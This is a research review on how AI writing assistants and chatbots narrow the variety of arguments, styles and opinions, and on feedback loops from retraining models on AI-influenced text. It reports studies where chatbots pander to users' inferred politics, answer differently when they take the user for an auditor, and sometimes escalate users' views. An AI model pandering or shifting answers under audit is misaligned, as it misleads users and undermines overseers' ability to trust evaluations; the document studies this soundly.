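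In this experiment, the passages that people wrote themselves were no more alike with a model than without one, and the lost variety came from the text the model contributed. By contrast, Bhat and colleagues analyzed writing sessions and found that topics the model suggested also appeared in what people typed themselves.

Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, found a similar pattern in fiction. Some writers in their experiment could get story ideas from a language model. Evaluators rated these writers' stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But the stories were also more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer benefits while readers get a narrower range of stories.

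The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) pooled six such comparisons with 1,017 participants and found that AI assistance reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations. The individual results varied widely, and excluding one outlier lowers the estimate to 0.66, which is still substantial.

A shared assistant can also make one population write more like another. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write in English about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and to draft an email asking their boss for leave. About half of each group received inline suggestions from GPT-4o. Its most common suggestions for the food and festival tasks included pizza, sushi and Christmas.

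The suggestions made Indian participants write more like Americans. Some of the change was in subject matter, such as which foods they chose, but they also described their own food and festivals more as an outsider would. Indian participants took 53 percent of their text from the model, compared with 42 percent for Americans, and edited its suggestions in slightly more of the tasks. In a preliminary check, GPT-4o switched to Indian suggestions once the text included some Indian context. Its bias could therefore have the most effect at the start of an essay, when people were still deciding what to write about. A model calibrated to American opinion could cause the same problem for Indian users, however accurately it represented Americans.

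### The range of arguments in a debate

*Argument Collapse* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2026) compared the arguments that people and language models make in answer to the same questions. The human texts were 1,039 short essays from 195 debates in the *New York Times* and 448 longer ones from 61 forums in *Boston Review*. GPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek and Minimax models wrote 23,381 essays on the same questions.

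An argument counts as unique if no other essay in its group makes substantially the same one. Since matches are more likely in a larger group, Kim and colleagues calculate the chance that an argument would have no match in a sample of fixed size. If d of the other n − 1 arguments match it, and the sample contains m arguments in total, that chance is

C(n − 1 − d, m − 1) / C(n − 1, m − 1),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For example, if two of nine writers make the same argument and the sample size is five, each of the two has a chance of 35/70, or one half. When five out of five models make the same argument, the chance is 0 for all of them. The uniqueness rate is the average of these chances.

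The *New York Times* debates gave these results:

| | Human writers | Models given only the question | Models asked for variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main arguments that are unique | 65.3% | 3.4% | 45% to 82% |
| Supporting arguments that are unique | 41.0% | 9.1% | 22.9% |
| Essays that support the proposal | 49.7% | 56.1% | 49.6% |
| Essays that take a strong stance | 76.1% | 63.4% | 66.4% |

The second row covers the 16 debates where enough people and models shared a main argument, and the last two rows cover yes-or-no questions. In one debate, about whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models recommended keeping basic hygiene but no longer pursuing total sterility. Two of the nine human writers made a similar argument. Others wrote about advertising, religious purification and how standards of cleanliness differ between cultures.

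The contrast between 65.3 and 3.4 percent is probably exaggerated. Kim and colleagues chose one representative argument for each model, which removes any variety among that model's own essays, but they counted every human writer separately. Newspaper editors also have good reason to invite contributors who disagree, so these writers were probably more varied than a random sample of the public. But the models also repeated each other's supporting arguments when they shared a main argument, and the gap in main arguments was large in *Boston Review* too, at 78.6 percent against 18.4.

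The third column of the table is the most relevant to calibration. When Kim and colleagues asked the models for a varied set of essays, the models' rate of support for the proposals was within 0.1 percentage points of the human rate. But each model produced only about half of the distinct arguments people had made. All five models together produced 98 percent of the arguments made by several people, but only 68 percent of those made by a single person. A model can therefore match a population's positions but omit many of its reasons, and a survey that records only positions would not reveal the omission.

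The models still repeated many of their arguments when given more information about each writer. Kim and colleagues supplied each human contributor's main argument, tone and a short biography, then asked the models to write from that person's perspective. On average, only 18.4 percent of a model's supporting arguments were unique across the people it was imitating. People tended to support their claims with specific cases, such as Hurricane Sandy in a debate about flood protection, while models more often cited unnamed research or general principles.

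Models wrote these essays without human help. Someone using an assistant can reject its argument or add another, so the results show what models produce but not how much of it ends up in people's writing.

### Forms of assistance that preserve variety

*Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a second assistant would help. The 247 participants each wrote an argumentative and a creative piece, either alone, with one general assistant, or with two assistants in different roles. The single assistant was either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2, and the pair was both models. For argumentative essays, one of the pair raised counterarguments and the other commented on logic and evidence. All the assistants mainly gave short feedback, and participants could ask them questions.

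The researchers extracted the key points from each essay and measured their average similarity across writers. It was 0.735 for people writing alone, 0.748 with one assistant and 0.737 with two. The increase with one assistant was small but statistically significant, so ideas can converge even when an assistant mostly comments on a draft. Both kinds of help improved the quality of the essays, with no statistically significant difference between them.

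The case for two assistants is weaker than those averages imply. The difference between one and two assistants just missed statistical significance (p = 0.065). Kumar and colleagues also changed two things at once by using models from two companies and giving them different roles. More people felt overwhelmed or confused with two assistants, and people found two less helpful than one. About 40 percent of those recruited did not produce usable essays, which the researchers attribute largely to automated respondents.

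Other results suggest that an assistant's instructions affect how much it makes people's ideas alike. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that giving the AI varied personas reduced homogenization in idea generation but needed more computation. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) points out that earlier studies covered only a few fixed combinations of assistants, tasks and users, so there is little basis for predicting how much variety a new product would remove.

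In *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini revise 1,375 student essays, about half on car-free cities and the rest on the US Electoral College. They asked the model to revise each essay three times, with requests to improve it, to strengthen its argument and add counterarguments, and to rewrite it freely. GPT-5 then scored all the versions.

Revision removed 68 to 78 percent of the variance in the essays' cohesion. The least cohesive third rose from 2.1 to 4.1 on a five-point scale and the most cohesive third from 3.5 to 4.1, so most of the lost variety was differences in skill. Asking for a general improvement or a free rewrite cut the variance in depth of argument by about half, while asking for a stronger argument increased it by 89 percent.

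The variance in the number and integration of viewpoints also rose, by 4 to 46 percent. Inoshita and colleagues count this as diversification, but it is weak evidence that the essays contained different views. Essays could vary in how many viewpoints they discuss while all drawing on the same short list. No students took part in the revisions, so nobody could reject a change.

### Changes in the positions people express

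Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They assigned 45 people to write without a language model and let 55 use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Twenty-eight of those 55 generated little or none of their text with it, and the other 27 relied on it heavily. A language model then classified each essay as for, against or neutral.

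The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among heavy users than in the control group, so if 30 percent of the control group's essays were neutral, about 51 percent of heavy users' essays would be. Light users' essays resembled those of the control group. Heavy users said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were about as satisfied with them as people who had written alone.

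The researchers randomly assigned access to the model, but participants chose how heavily to use it. People without a firm view on money and happiness may have been more willing to let the model write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one anyway. We therefore can't tell from the experiment how much of the increase the model caused.

A second test avoided this problem by comparing different revisions of the same essays. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, 86 university students had written essays about self-driving cars, received comments from an expert and revised their drafts. Abdulhai and colleagues had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic revise the same drafts using the same comments. The students had made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes, mostly in the same direction, towards greater support for self-driving cars.

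Asking only for grammar corrections did not reliably prevent this. One student had concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". The corrected version dropped "perhaps", which turned a doubt into a firm statement, and added "until we can implement them efficiently to truly reap their advantages", which assumed the technology would eventually bring benefits. The students had no chance to object, as in Inoshita and colleagues' test.

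Abdulhai and colleagues also studied peer reviews for a large machine-learning conference in 2026. A detection tool classified 21 percent of the conference's reviews as AI-generated, although the organisers had prohibited such reviews. On 9,000 papers that received one human and one AI-generated review, the average score was 4.43 from the AI-generated reviews and 4.13 from the human ones. The AI-generated reviews commented on reproducibility more than twice as often, and less often on whether a paper was clear or relevant. The comparison depends on the detector's accuracy, but it suggests that changes of this kind also occur outside the laboratory, in a setting where senior colleagues can see reviewers' names.

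### How readers see AI-assisted opinions

The largest experiment, reported in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), examined what readers infer about a writer, using five studies in Britain. In the first three, 2,939 people wrote about political proposals with and without AI. Another 11,091 people rated the paragraphs from two of those studies without knowing that AI might be involved.

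The main study had 1,501 writers and worked as follows:

1. Each writer rated their agreement with a proposal from 0 to 100, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words.
2. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o wrote another paragraph from one of these three inputs.
3. The writer edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then said which paragraph they would rather use to explain their view.
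4. Readers rated both paragraphs on 29 attributes, including the writer's position, confidence, emotions, education and income.

Writers changed the AI's paragraph only 23 percent of the time, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63 percent of cases. Saving effort can't explain this preference, because they had already written their own. About half of those who preferred the AI's version said it expressed their opinion better.

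AI assistance changed readers' impressions of the writers. On 100-point scales, AI-assisted writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident. They also seemed more optimistic and less angry, and readers thought they were better educated and had higher incomes. Ratings changed significantly on all 29 attributes, and no two models produced significant changes in opposite directions. The effects were smaller but still present when the model had the writer's full paragraph to work from. Röttger and colleagues also compared readers' impressions with what the writers had said about themselves and found that AI assistance made the impressions less accurate.

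Perceived variety fell on 22 of the 29 attributes. For confidence, for example, writers whose own paragraphs scored at the tenth percentile gained 18.3 points from AI assistance, while those at the ninetieth gained only 2.6, so the average rose and the standard deviation fell from 24.1 to 20.5.

AI assistance can make opinions look both more extreme and more alike. Suppose readers rate four people's own paragraphs at 35, 45, 55 and 65 on a scale where 50 is neutral, and rate their AI-assisted paragraphs at 30, 30, 70 and 70. The average distance from neutral rises from 10 points to 20, and the two sides look further apart. But the differences within each side disappear, and all four writers seem equally committed. Researchers could therefore find homogenization or polarization in the same paragraphs, depending on whether they measured how much strength of opinion varied or how far apart the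 two sides were.

These findings seem to conflict with the neutral essays in Abdulhai and colleagues' experiment and with the weaker stances that Kim and colleagues found. Differences in the prompts may explain much of this. Röttger and colleagues always gave the model the writer's position or reasons, while Kim and colleagues' standard prompt contained only the question. A model may hedge when it has to choose a position and argue firmly when a user supplies one. If so, the same assistant would make undecided people sound balanced and people with mild opinions sound sure of themselves. No experiment has yet varied only this part of the prompt.

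### Warnings, instructions and reranking

Writers welcomed some of these changes. They rated how acceptable each would be on a scale from 0 to 100, giving an average of 81 to AI making their writing clearer but only 35 to AI making their political views seem more extreme. Röttger and colleagues therefore tested whether people accepted the more extreme text because they hadn't noticed the problem. In a second study of 669 writers, some had to acknowledge a warning before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. Neither warnings about unwelcome changes nor warnings about welcome ones reliably affected how often people edited or preferred the AI's text.

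The third study, with 769 writers, tried to change the output itself. Röttger and colleagues first added a 113-word instruction to the prompt, telling the model that it tends to exaggerate and asking it to preserve the writer's stance. Perceived extremity rose by 6.2 points with this instruction and 7.4 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

Reranking worked better, reducing the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. Röttger and colleagues used the ratings from the main study to train two models that predict how readers will perceive a text. One used the writer's bullet points to estimate how extreme the writer's own paragraph would seem. The other estimated how extreme each of several candidate paragraphs from the AI would seem. The system then showed the writer the candidate closest to the first model's estimate, with a larger penalty for exaggerating a view than for softening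 it.

Choosing less extreme paragraphs also made the assistant less popular. Writers preferred the AI's paragraph in 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent. Because readers tend to see extreme writers as confident, clear and knowledgeable, the change also removed about a quarter of the gains in perceived confidence and clarity. Röttger and colleagues conclude that developers will have little incentive to reduce these distortions unless someone finds a way around the trade-off.

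### From approved text to public opinion

People publish or send much of the AI-assisted text they approve, and others then treat it as evidence of what the public thinks. A city council may count the letters it receives, and a developer may calibrate a model to online posts. If AI assistance has changed the positions in those texts, both will see a change of opinion that may not have happened.

Suppose 30 percent of people would write a neutral letter about car-free streets without help, and a quarter of all letter writers rely heavily on an assistant, which raises the neutral share among them to 51 percent. About 35 percent of all letters will then be neutral, though nobody has changed their mind and a private poll would still show the original opinions.

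Calibrating the next model to such texts creates a feedback loop in expressed opinion. The weighted average from the theory of performative prediction applies here if r is the fraction of positions in public text that come from the model rather than the writer. If 40 percent of people privately support a proposal, and each model expresses support 5 points more often than the text it was calibrated to, support in public text settles at 42.5 percent when a third of the positions come from the model and at 45 percent when half do. In these experiments, models supplied between a third and a half of the words, but this doesn't show what fraction of the positions they supplied.

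Writing style can go through a similar loop. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, modelled writers who adapt to a shared language model while developers retrain it on their texts. If all writers are equally open to the language model, each settles at a weighted average of their preferred style and the model's, with weight r on the model's. Differences between writers shrink to a fraction 1 − r of their original size, whether or not developers retrain the model. With retraining, the shared style ends up at an average of the writers' own preferences instead of at the original model's style. In this theory, language models that adapt to individual writers can preserve more variety. The paper also shows that people may conform more than is best for the group because they don't consider how their distinctiveness benefits others,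 which is the same kind of dilemma that Doshi and Hauser described. The theory covers only style, and its result would carry over to opinions only if people averaged their views with the assistant's in the same way.

Developers can also train a model directly on users' approval by rewarding it for producing the drafts that users choose. The writers in Röttger and colleagues' study preferred the standard assistant's paragraphs more often than the reranked ones, so training on such choices would tend to restore the exaggeration that reranking had removed. Automated scoring could similarly narrow the range of arguments. Kim and colleagues tested six evaluators, including two reward models trained on human preferences. All six tended to favour essays with common arguments over essays with unique ones, with splits ranging from roughly 60–40 to 75–25.

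Changes in expressed opinion can later change private opinion, because writers may come to believe what they have written, as the co-writing experiments found, and readers may be persuaded by it. In Röttger and colleagues' final study, 7,996 people rated their agreement with proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI-assisted paragraphs moved them 1.4 points further towards the writer's apparent position than human paragraphs did. The difference was 2.9 points where AI had changed readers' impressions of the writer most, and close to zero where it had changed them least. Part of this contrast probably arises because AI changed impressions most when the original writing was weak, and it is easy to be more persuasive than weak writing.

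## Evidence from chatbots and platforms in use

Laboratory experiments last one sitting, or a few months at most. To observe the whole feedback loop, researchers need records of many people using the same system while its developer keeps retraining it.

### Chat logs before and after a new version

Qiu and colleagues, whose model of lock-in appears above, looked for such a loop in WildChat. This public dataset contains 837,989 conversations that 167,062 users had with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 through a free website over about a year. They reasoned that if people and models keep learning from each other, the ideas in users' own messages should become less varied, and that this decline should steepen when a model version trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

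They measured variety in four steps:

1. A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, such as "climate change" or "world cup".
2. An algorithm grouped about 5.4 million concepts into clusters by meaning, and the clusters into larger clusters, until everything formed one tree.
3. A second language model picked out the 2.5 percent of concepts most closely tied to morality, politics or religion, which the researchers call value-laden.
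4. For random pairs of concepts from users' messages, the researchers found the smallest cluster containing both.

The resulting score, lineage diversity, is

D = 1 − log E[T / T(u, v)] / log T,

where T is the number of concepts in the whole tree, T(u, v) is the number in the smallest cluster that contains both u and v, and E is the average over random pairs. A score of 1 means that the concepts are unrelated, and 0 means that they are all the same. In a tree of a million concepts, if every pair shares a cluster of 1,000, the score is 0.5.

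The formula averages the ratios before taking the logarithm, so the closest pairs affect the score most. In the same tree, if 99 pairs in 100 are unrelated and the remaining pair is one concept repeated, the average ratio is about 10,000 and the score drops from 1 to 0.33. A few heavily repeated topics can therefore lower the score sharply, even if everything else people write about is as varied as before.

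Automated traffic is one source of repetition. Qiu and colleagues removed 97,809 conversations that opened with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others, mostly from people who used the site to run their own software for free. Both of their hypotheses got stronger support when they left these conversations in, which suggests that the measure is sensitive to traffic unrelated to anyone's beliefs.

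Over the year, value-laden diversity fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5. People may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues doubt that this explains such a large difference on value-laden topics.

The analysis of the version changes used a regression kink design, which fits one curve to the data just before a date and another to the data just after it, then tests whether the slope changes abruptly. Most other influences, such as a growing user base, change gradually and shouldn't abruptly change the slope on that date. Three version changes had enough data, two for GPT-3.5 and one for GPT-4, and value-laden diversity turned downward at all three. The evidence was weakest for the later GPT-3.5 update, where four of the five alternative measures showed no significant fall.

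Qiu and colleagues also estimated how diversity varied for each of the most active 1 percent of users with the number of version changes so far, controlling for the date, language, length of conversations and other factors. All six estimates, one for each way of measuring diversity, were negative, but only two were statistically significant. The estimate for the main measure, based on 181 users, just missed significance (p = 0.07). Because the six estimates come from overlapping conversations, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

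Even a clear drop at every version change wouldn't show that retraining on users' opinions caused it. A new version may differ from the old one in skill, speed, style and willingness to discuss certain subjects. Any of these could change what people ask about, so a version trained without any user data could change the trend in the same way. Outsiders also don't know how much of the new training data came from users or whether that data contained opinions. Qiu and colleagues write that they are not yet certain why the drops occur.

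Lineage diversity also measures which concepts people mention rather than their opinions. Arguments for and against abortion rights involve much the same concepts, so the score wouldn't change if people settled on one position but kept discussing the same range of issues.

The people in the dataset were also unusual. Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), in *AI Pandering*, examined several hundred thousand of the same conversations and found only 39 users who called themselves liberal and three who called themselves conservative. They describe many WildChat users as enthusiasts testing the technology's limits. The WildChat analysis is consistent with a feedback loop, but equally so with enthusiasts finding new uses for each new model.

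### Forum posts and the problem of length

Online forums have longer records, which start well before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Researchers often turn each post into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and calculate the average cosine similarity between pairs of posts for each month. Cosine similarity measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same direction. A rise in the average after ChatGPT's release does not by itself show that AI has made people write or think more alike.

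An earlier study by Liu found that after late 2022, conservatives' comments in Reddit's r/AskConservatives became more alike than the previous trend predicted, while liberals' comments in r/AskALiberal changed much less. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, reanalyzed the same 6.06 million comments and showed that most of this difference came from the length of the comments.

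The original study used DeBERTa, which was not trained to compare sentences. Its embeddings make long comments look more alike than short ones, whatever the comments say. Liu and Shu cut 20,000 long comments to their first 10 words and found an average similarity of 0.904. The average rose to 0.968 when they used the first 150 words instead. That increase is eight times the effect reported for conservatives.

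The average conservative comment shrank from 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed about the same length. While comments were getting shorter, their similarity, as measured by DeBERTa, fell, which looked like growing variety. This apparent trend ended when comments stopped getting shorter. Because the statistical analysis projected the earlier trend forward, the levelling-off appeared as a jump towards uniformity.

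Liu and Shu confirmed this with a placebo test. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, drawn from any group and any month, so only the pattern of lengths remained. Over 50 repetitions, the scrambled data reproduced 81 percent of the reported difference between conservatives and liberals. When they compared only comments of similar length, the difference was no longer statistically significant with DeBERTa or with either of two models built for comparing sentences.

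The same error can arise when texts get longer. On Super User and Unix & Linux, two technical question-and-answer sites, DeBERTa similarity jumped by about 1.6 times its usual monthly variation after ChatGPT's release. Answers on both sites had grown slightly longer, and the placebo produced an even larger jump.

News can also mislead researchers. Across 30 major political events, comments in both forums became more alike in the week of the event and the week after, because more people were discussing the same subject. The effect had disappeared by the sixth week. The WildChat analysis could have the same problem, since a dominant news story would narrow the range of topics users raise. The length problem probably affects that analysis less, because Qiu and colleagues embedded short concepts instead of whole messages.

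The corrected data show a large change, but it came too early for ChatGPT to have caused it. Liu and Shu measured the distance between the average left-wing and the average right-wing comment within each forum. That distance fell by 88 percent in r/AskConservatives and by 69 percent in r/AskALiberal between 2019 and 2022. A program trained to tell the two camps' comments apart also got worse at it, with its score in r/AskConservatives falling from 0.69 to 0.57, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. After 2022 the distance stayed flat in one forum and rose slightly in the other. A researcher who compared only 2019 with 2024 might have credited ChatGPT with bringing the camps together. Liu and Shu don't know why the two sides converged or how much of the change came from newcomers.

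Liu and Shu's criticism applies most strongly to studies that compare texts from different periods. They reviewed 31 studies that used embeddings to measure homogenization and rated each one's risk of the length error. Half of the 12 studies that compared periods had a medium or higher risk, including work on online reviews, petitions and college admissions essays. As far as they could verify, none of the 12 had adjusted its similarity scores for length. The ratings show where the error could occur, but finding out whether it did would require reanalyzing each result.

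Randomised experiments are safer because the groups write at the same time on the same task. Liu and Shu reanalysed the stories from Doshi and Hauser's experiment and found the homogenising effect of AI ideas with all three embedding models. But AI-assisted stories were 10 to 17 percent longer, and when they adjusted for length, the effect narrowly missed significance with one of the models, DeBERTa (p = 0.06). A popular correction, which subtracts the average embedding and rescales the result, reversed the effect, so it can hide real homogenisation.

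The criticism doesn't apply to experiments that measured something other than embeddings. Kim and colleagues counted matching arguments, and Röttger and colleagues asked human readers to rate each text. Their findings concern how AI assistance affects a text. No comparably sound study has yet shown that AI made a whole platform more uniform.

### Words that people adopted and dropped

Changes in word use give clearer evidence that language models have affected public text. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) tracks how often papers on a large preprint server use 20 words typical of language models. Between 2015 and 2025, their share of all words rose from 0.24 to 0.55 percent in abstracts and from 0.11 to 0.25 percent in the body of the papers. The increase was about 130 percent in both, so it was not limited to abstracts, the part authors are most likely to polish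 with AI. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) reports that the odds of a medical preprint's abstract containing at least one of eight such words quadrupled after ChatGPT's release.

People can share some favourite words and still write in varied ways. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, studied all 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the largest conference on human-computer interaction. After 2023, vocabulary within papers became 19 percent more varied on a measure that adjusts for length. The share of four-word phrases that appeared in more than one paper rose from about 0.39 percent in the 2010s to 0.42–0.45 percent in 2021–2025, then returned to 0.39 percent in 2026, when AI use was probably at its highest.

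The rise in shared phrases also began three conferences before any author could have used ChatGPT. Kosch and colleagues conclude that language models sped up changes in style that had already begun, and that CHI papers did not become uniform. They treat the figures for 2026 with caution because some may reflect how the publisher produced the files. An earlier version of their phrase count showed a false decline caused by the publisher's copyright notice. None of these measures covers the ideas in the papers.

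Some of the new words soon became rare again. "Delve" appeared 0.07 times per 10,000 words in CHI papers in 2022, 0.64 times in 2024 and 0.06 times in 2026, by which time it was widely known as a sign of AI writing. "Underscore" kept rising over the same years, from 0.12 to 0.83 and then 1.23. Kosch and colleagues report that Geng and Trotta had noticed this split earlier. Several words fell sharply after people publicly identified them as typical of language models in early 2024, while plainer ones such as "significant" kept rising. *Estimating the prevalence of LLM-assisted text in scholarly writing* (2025) lists "crucial", "additionally" and "comprehensive" among the words that kept rising.

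Geng and Trotta believe that authors adapted how they used the tools. *How much are LLMs changing the language of academic papers after ChatGPT?* (2025) suggests that authors leave "underscore" in place because it sounds natural in a scientific paper. *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) reports that the overall frequency of marker words in engineering abstracts fell by 12 percent between June and December 2025. Some of the decline may come from newer models using other words rather than from authors' choices.

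If authors did drop these words deliberately, the feedback strength r varies across the things a model produces. People can resist an influence that they and their readers recognise, especially when it might embarrass them. Influence on opinions is harder to recognise, because nobody can tell from a neighbour's view on car-free streets that it came from an assistant. In Williams-Ceci and colleagues' experiments, even people warned about a biased assistant moved towards its side.

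A few studies have looked for the same words in speech, where no assistant is writing the sentences. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports moderate increases in most AI-associated words in unscripted spoken English, smaller than the increases in writing. Some of these words may have been spreading already, with language models amplifying the trend, and the data can't show what speech would have been like without the models. To address that problem, Yakura and colleagues, in a study summarised by Kosch and colleagues, estimated how often speakers on academic podcasts would have used the words if ChatGPT had not appeared, and attributed the excess to its release. Transcripts of such speech can end up in later training data, so vocabulary may be the first thing to have passed from models to people and back into models.

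### Do chatbots moderate their users or agree with them?

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* published an optimistic audit of what chatbots say about politics to different people. Burn-Murdoch's *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite* found that all the chatbots tested nudged people away from the most extreme positions. Grok guided conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek guided them towards the centre-left. The nudges away from extremes remained when the chatbots knew a user's political leanings.

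The "people" in Burn-Murdoch's analysis were language models playing survey respondents. James Rosen-Birch, writing in UnHerd (2026), explains that Burn-Murdoch calculated each user's final opinion as 80 percent of their starting opinion plus 20 percent of the chatbot's answer. This is the weighted average from the theory of performative prediction, with an assumed r of 0.2. It automatically moderates users' opinions unless the chatbot's answers are extreme. On a scale from 0 to 100, a chatbot that always answers 45 would move users at 0, 50 and 100 to 9, 49 and 89.

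Burn-Murdoch based the 20 percent figure on a persuasion experiment, but Rosen-Birch objects that the models in that experiment were instructed to persuade. An ordinary chatbot may have a smaller effect or none. When Hewitt and colleagues had thousands of real people discuss policy with ordinary chatbots, the spread of opinion did not shrink. The *Financial Times* analysis is therefore better evidence of what chatbots say than of how they affect their users.

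Even a chatbot's political direction depends on the test. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that the *Washington Post* found Grok leaned left more often than not. In the same test, GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of cases, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93 percent.

Chatbots adjust their answers to whoever seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models the 500 most partisan questions from a set of Pew surveys. When the models had no information about the user, their answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70 to 77 percent of questions. When the user claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14 and 43 percent. When the user claimed to be a progressive Democrat,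 it rose only to between 85 and 93 percent.

The models had less room to move left, which explains some of the imbalance. Törnberg and Schimmel also asked the models to predict which answer the user wanted. With no information about the user, the models picked the option favoured by Democrats 75 percent of the time, and in a separate test they usually identified the user as a researcher or pollster. A standard audit may therefore partly measure how a model responds when the user seems to be an auditor. Törnberg and Schimmel acknowledge that a model's account of what a user wants doesn't prove how it chose its own answer.

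In *AI Pandering*, Bisbee and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT and Grok adapt to politics that a user never states. A DeepSeek model played users with one of five political identities, from right-wing populist to anti-establishment progressive, and argued with the chatbots about immigration, elections and vaccines. The simulated user tried to persuade the chatbot and ended the conversation once it judged that the chatbot had agreed or never would. The chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60 to 90 percent of conversations, according to the abstract, and recommended different news sources to users with different politics.

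The chatbots adapted less on some matters of fact. After the conversations, the researchers asked them whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave a plain no to 60 to 70 percent of the right-wing populists and to more than 85 percent of centrists and liberals. Asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, it said no to practically everyone. Bisbee and colleagues suggest that chatbots adapt where a question leaves room for hedging, and that developers have strong reasons to prevent false medical claims.

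Simulated users are imperfect stand-ins for people. They express their politics more clearly and consistently than most people do, so Bisbee and colleagues regard their estimates as an upper limit. They also had instructions to persuade, whereas many real users only want an answer. Above all, because the user is a language model, this kind of audit can measure how far a chatbot moves towards its user but not how far a person would move towards the chatbot.

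To check their result on real conversations, Bisbee and colleagues returned to WildChat. They compiled 60 pairs of politically loaded terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and used them to score the user's and the chatbot's sides of 7,674 conversations from −1 for purely liberal terms to +1 for purely conservative ones. They left out conversations in which the user had asked for a particular political perspective. Each one-point rise in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point rise in the chatbot's. When they compared different conversations by the same user, the figure was 0.42.

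A chatbot can repeat a user's term without agreeing with the user, though. One that explains why claims of "voter fraud" are false will probably use that phrase. The result shows that chatbots pick up real users' wording after only a sentence or two, but it can't show how often they adopt those users' opinions.

The moderating pattern and the agreeable pattern can occur in the same conversation. Suppose a chatbot would answer 45 to a stranger but answers 72 to a user whose opinion is 100. Bisbee and colleagues would see that the chatbot had moved 27 points towards the user, and Burn-Murdoch would see that it was still 28 points more moderate than the user.

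### Sycophancy as a force in the loop

A small extension of the weighted average shows how the two patterns would affect the loop. Let k be the fraction of the distance from its default answer to the user's current opinion that the chatbot moves:

chatbot's answer = (1 − k) × default answer + k × user's current opinion.

At k = 0 the chatbot tells everyone the same thing, and at k = 1 it repeats each user's opinion. In the example above, k is about one half. Suppose that users then average the answer with their independent opinion, as before, giving the answer a weight of r. After many rounds, each person's distance from the average opinion is

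(1 − r) / (1 − r × k)

times what it would have been without the chatbot. The variance of opinion changes by the square of that factor. These are the results for r = 0.2:

| k | What the chatbot does | Variance compared with no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives everyone its default answer | 64% |
| 0.5 | Goes halfway to the user's opinion | 79% |
| 1 | Repeats the user's opinion | 100% |
| 1.5 | Exaggerates the user's opinion | 131% |

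On these assumptions, sycophancy protects variety up to the point where the chatbot merely repeats what users think. It also weakens the effect of a model's own bias. In the earlier example with r = 0.8, a constant error of 5 points raised support for a proposal from 40 to 60 percent. If the model moved its answers halfway toward each user's opinion, support would rise only to 50 percent.

A chatbot drives people apart if k is above 1, which would require it to answer a mild supporter with the arguments of a strong one. Röttger and colleagues found something similar in drafting, where AI-assisted paragraphs made writers seem more extreme than paragraphs they wrote themselves. Bisbee and colleagues report that some of their conversations escalated until the chatbot encouraged users to act on their views. Neither result measures k, which probably varies with the topic and the user. If a chatbot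 adapts more to conservatives than to liberals, for example, conservatives would keep more of their original opinions, and liberals would end up closer to the default.

For people with no independent opinion to return to, partial sycophancy slows convergence on the chatbot's default answer but doesn't prevent it. Each round closes a fraction r × (1 − k) of the gap between the user and the default answer. With r = 0.2, the gap shrinks by 20 percent a round if the chatbot never adapts and by 10 percent if it moves halfway toward the user's opinion.

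Sycophancy also makes calibration harder to judge. Suppose residents mention their views on car-free streets when they ask for advice, and an assistant repeats each resident's view back. Across all its conversations, it will recommend the three options in the proportions 60/30/10, as a calibrated assistant would. But unlike a calibrated assistant, which gives many residents an answer they don't hold, it gives nobody a reason to reconsider. An auditor who looked only at the totals could not tell the two assistants apart, and one who asked the question without describing a user might get an answer that few real users see.

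The weighted average leaves out how strongly people hold their opinions. Someone who is unsure about the streets may treat an assistant's agreement as a second opinion, although the assistant has only repeated their own. If that happens often, people could become more certain without changing their answers, and a survey that records only which option they prefer would show no change.

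## Whether the loop preserves or erodes a society's capacity to change its mind

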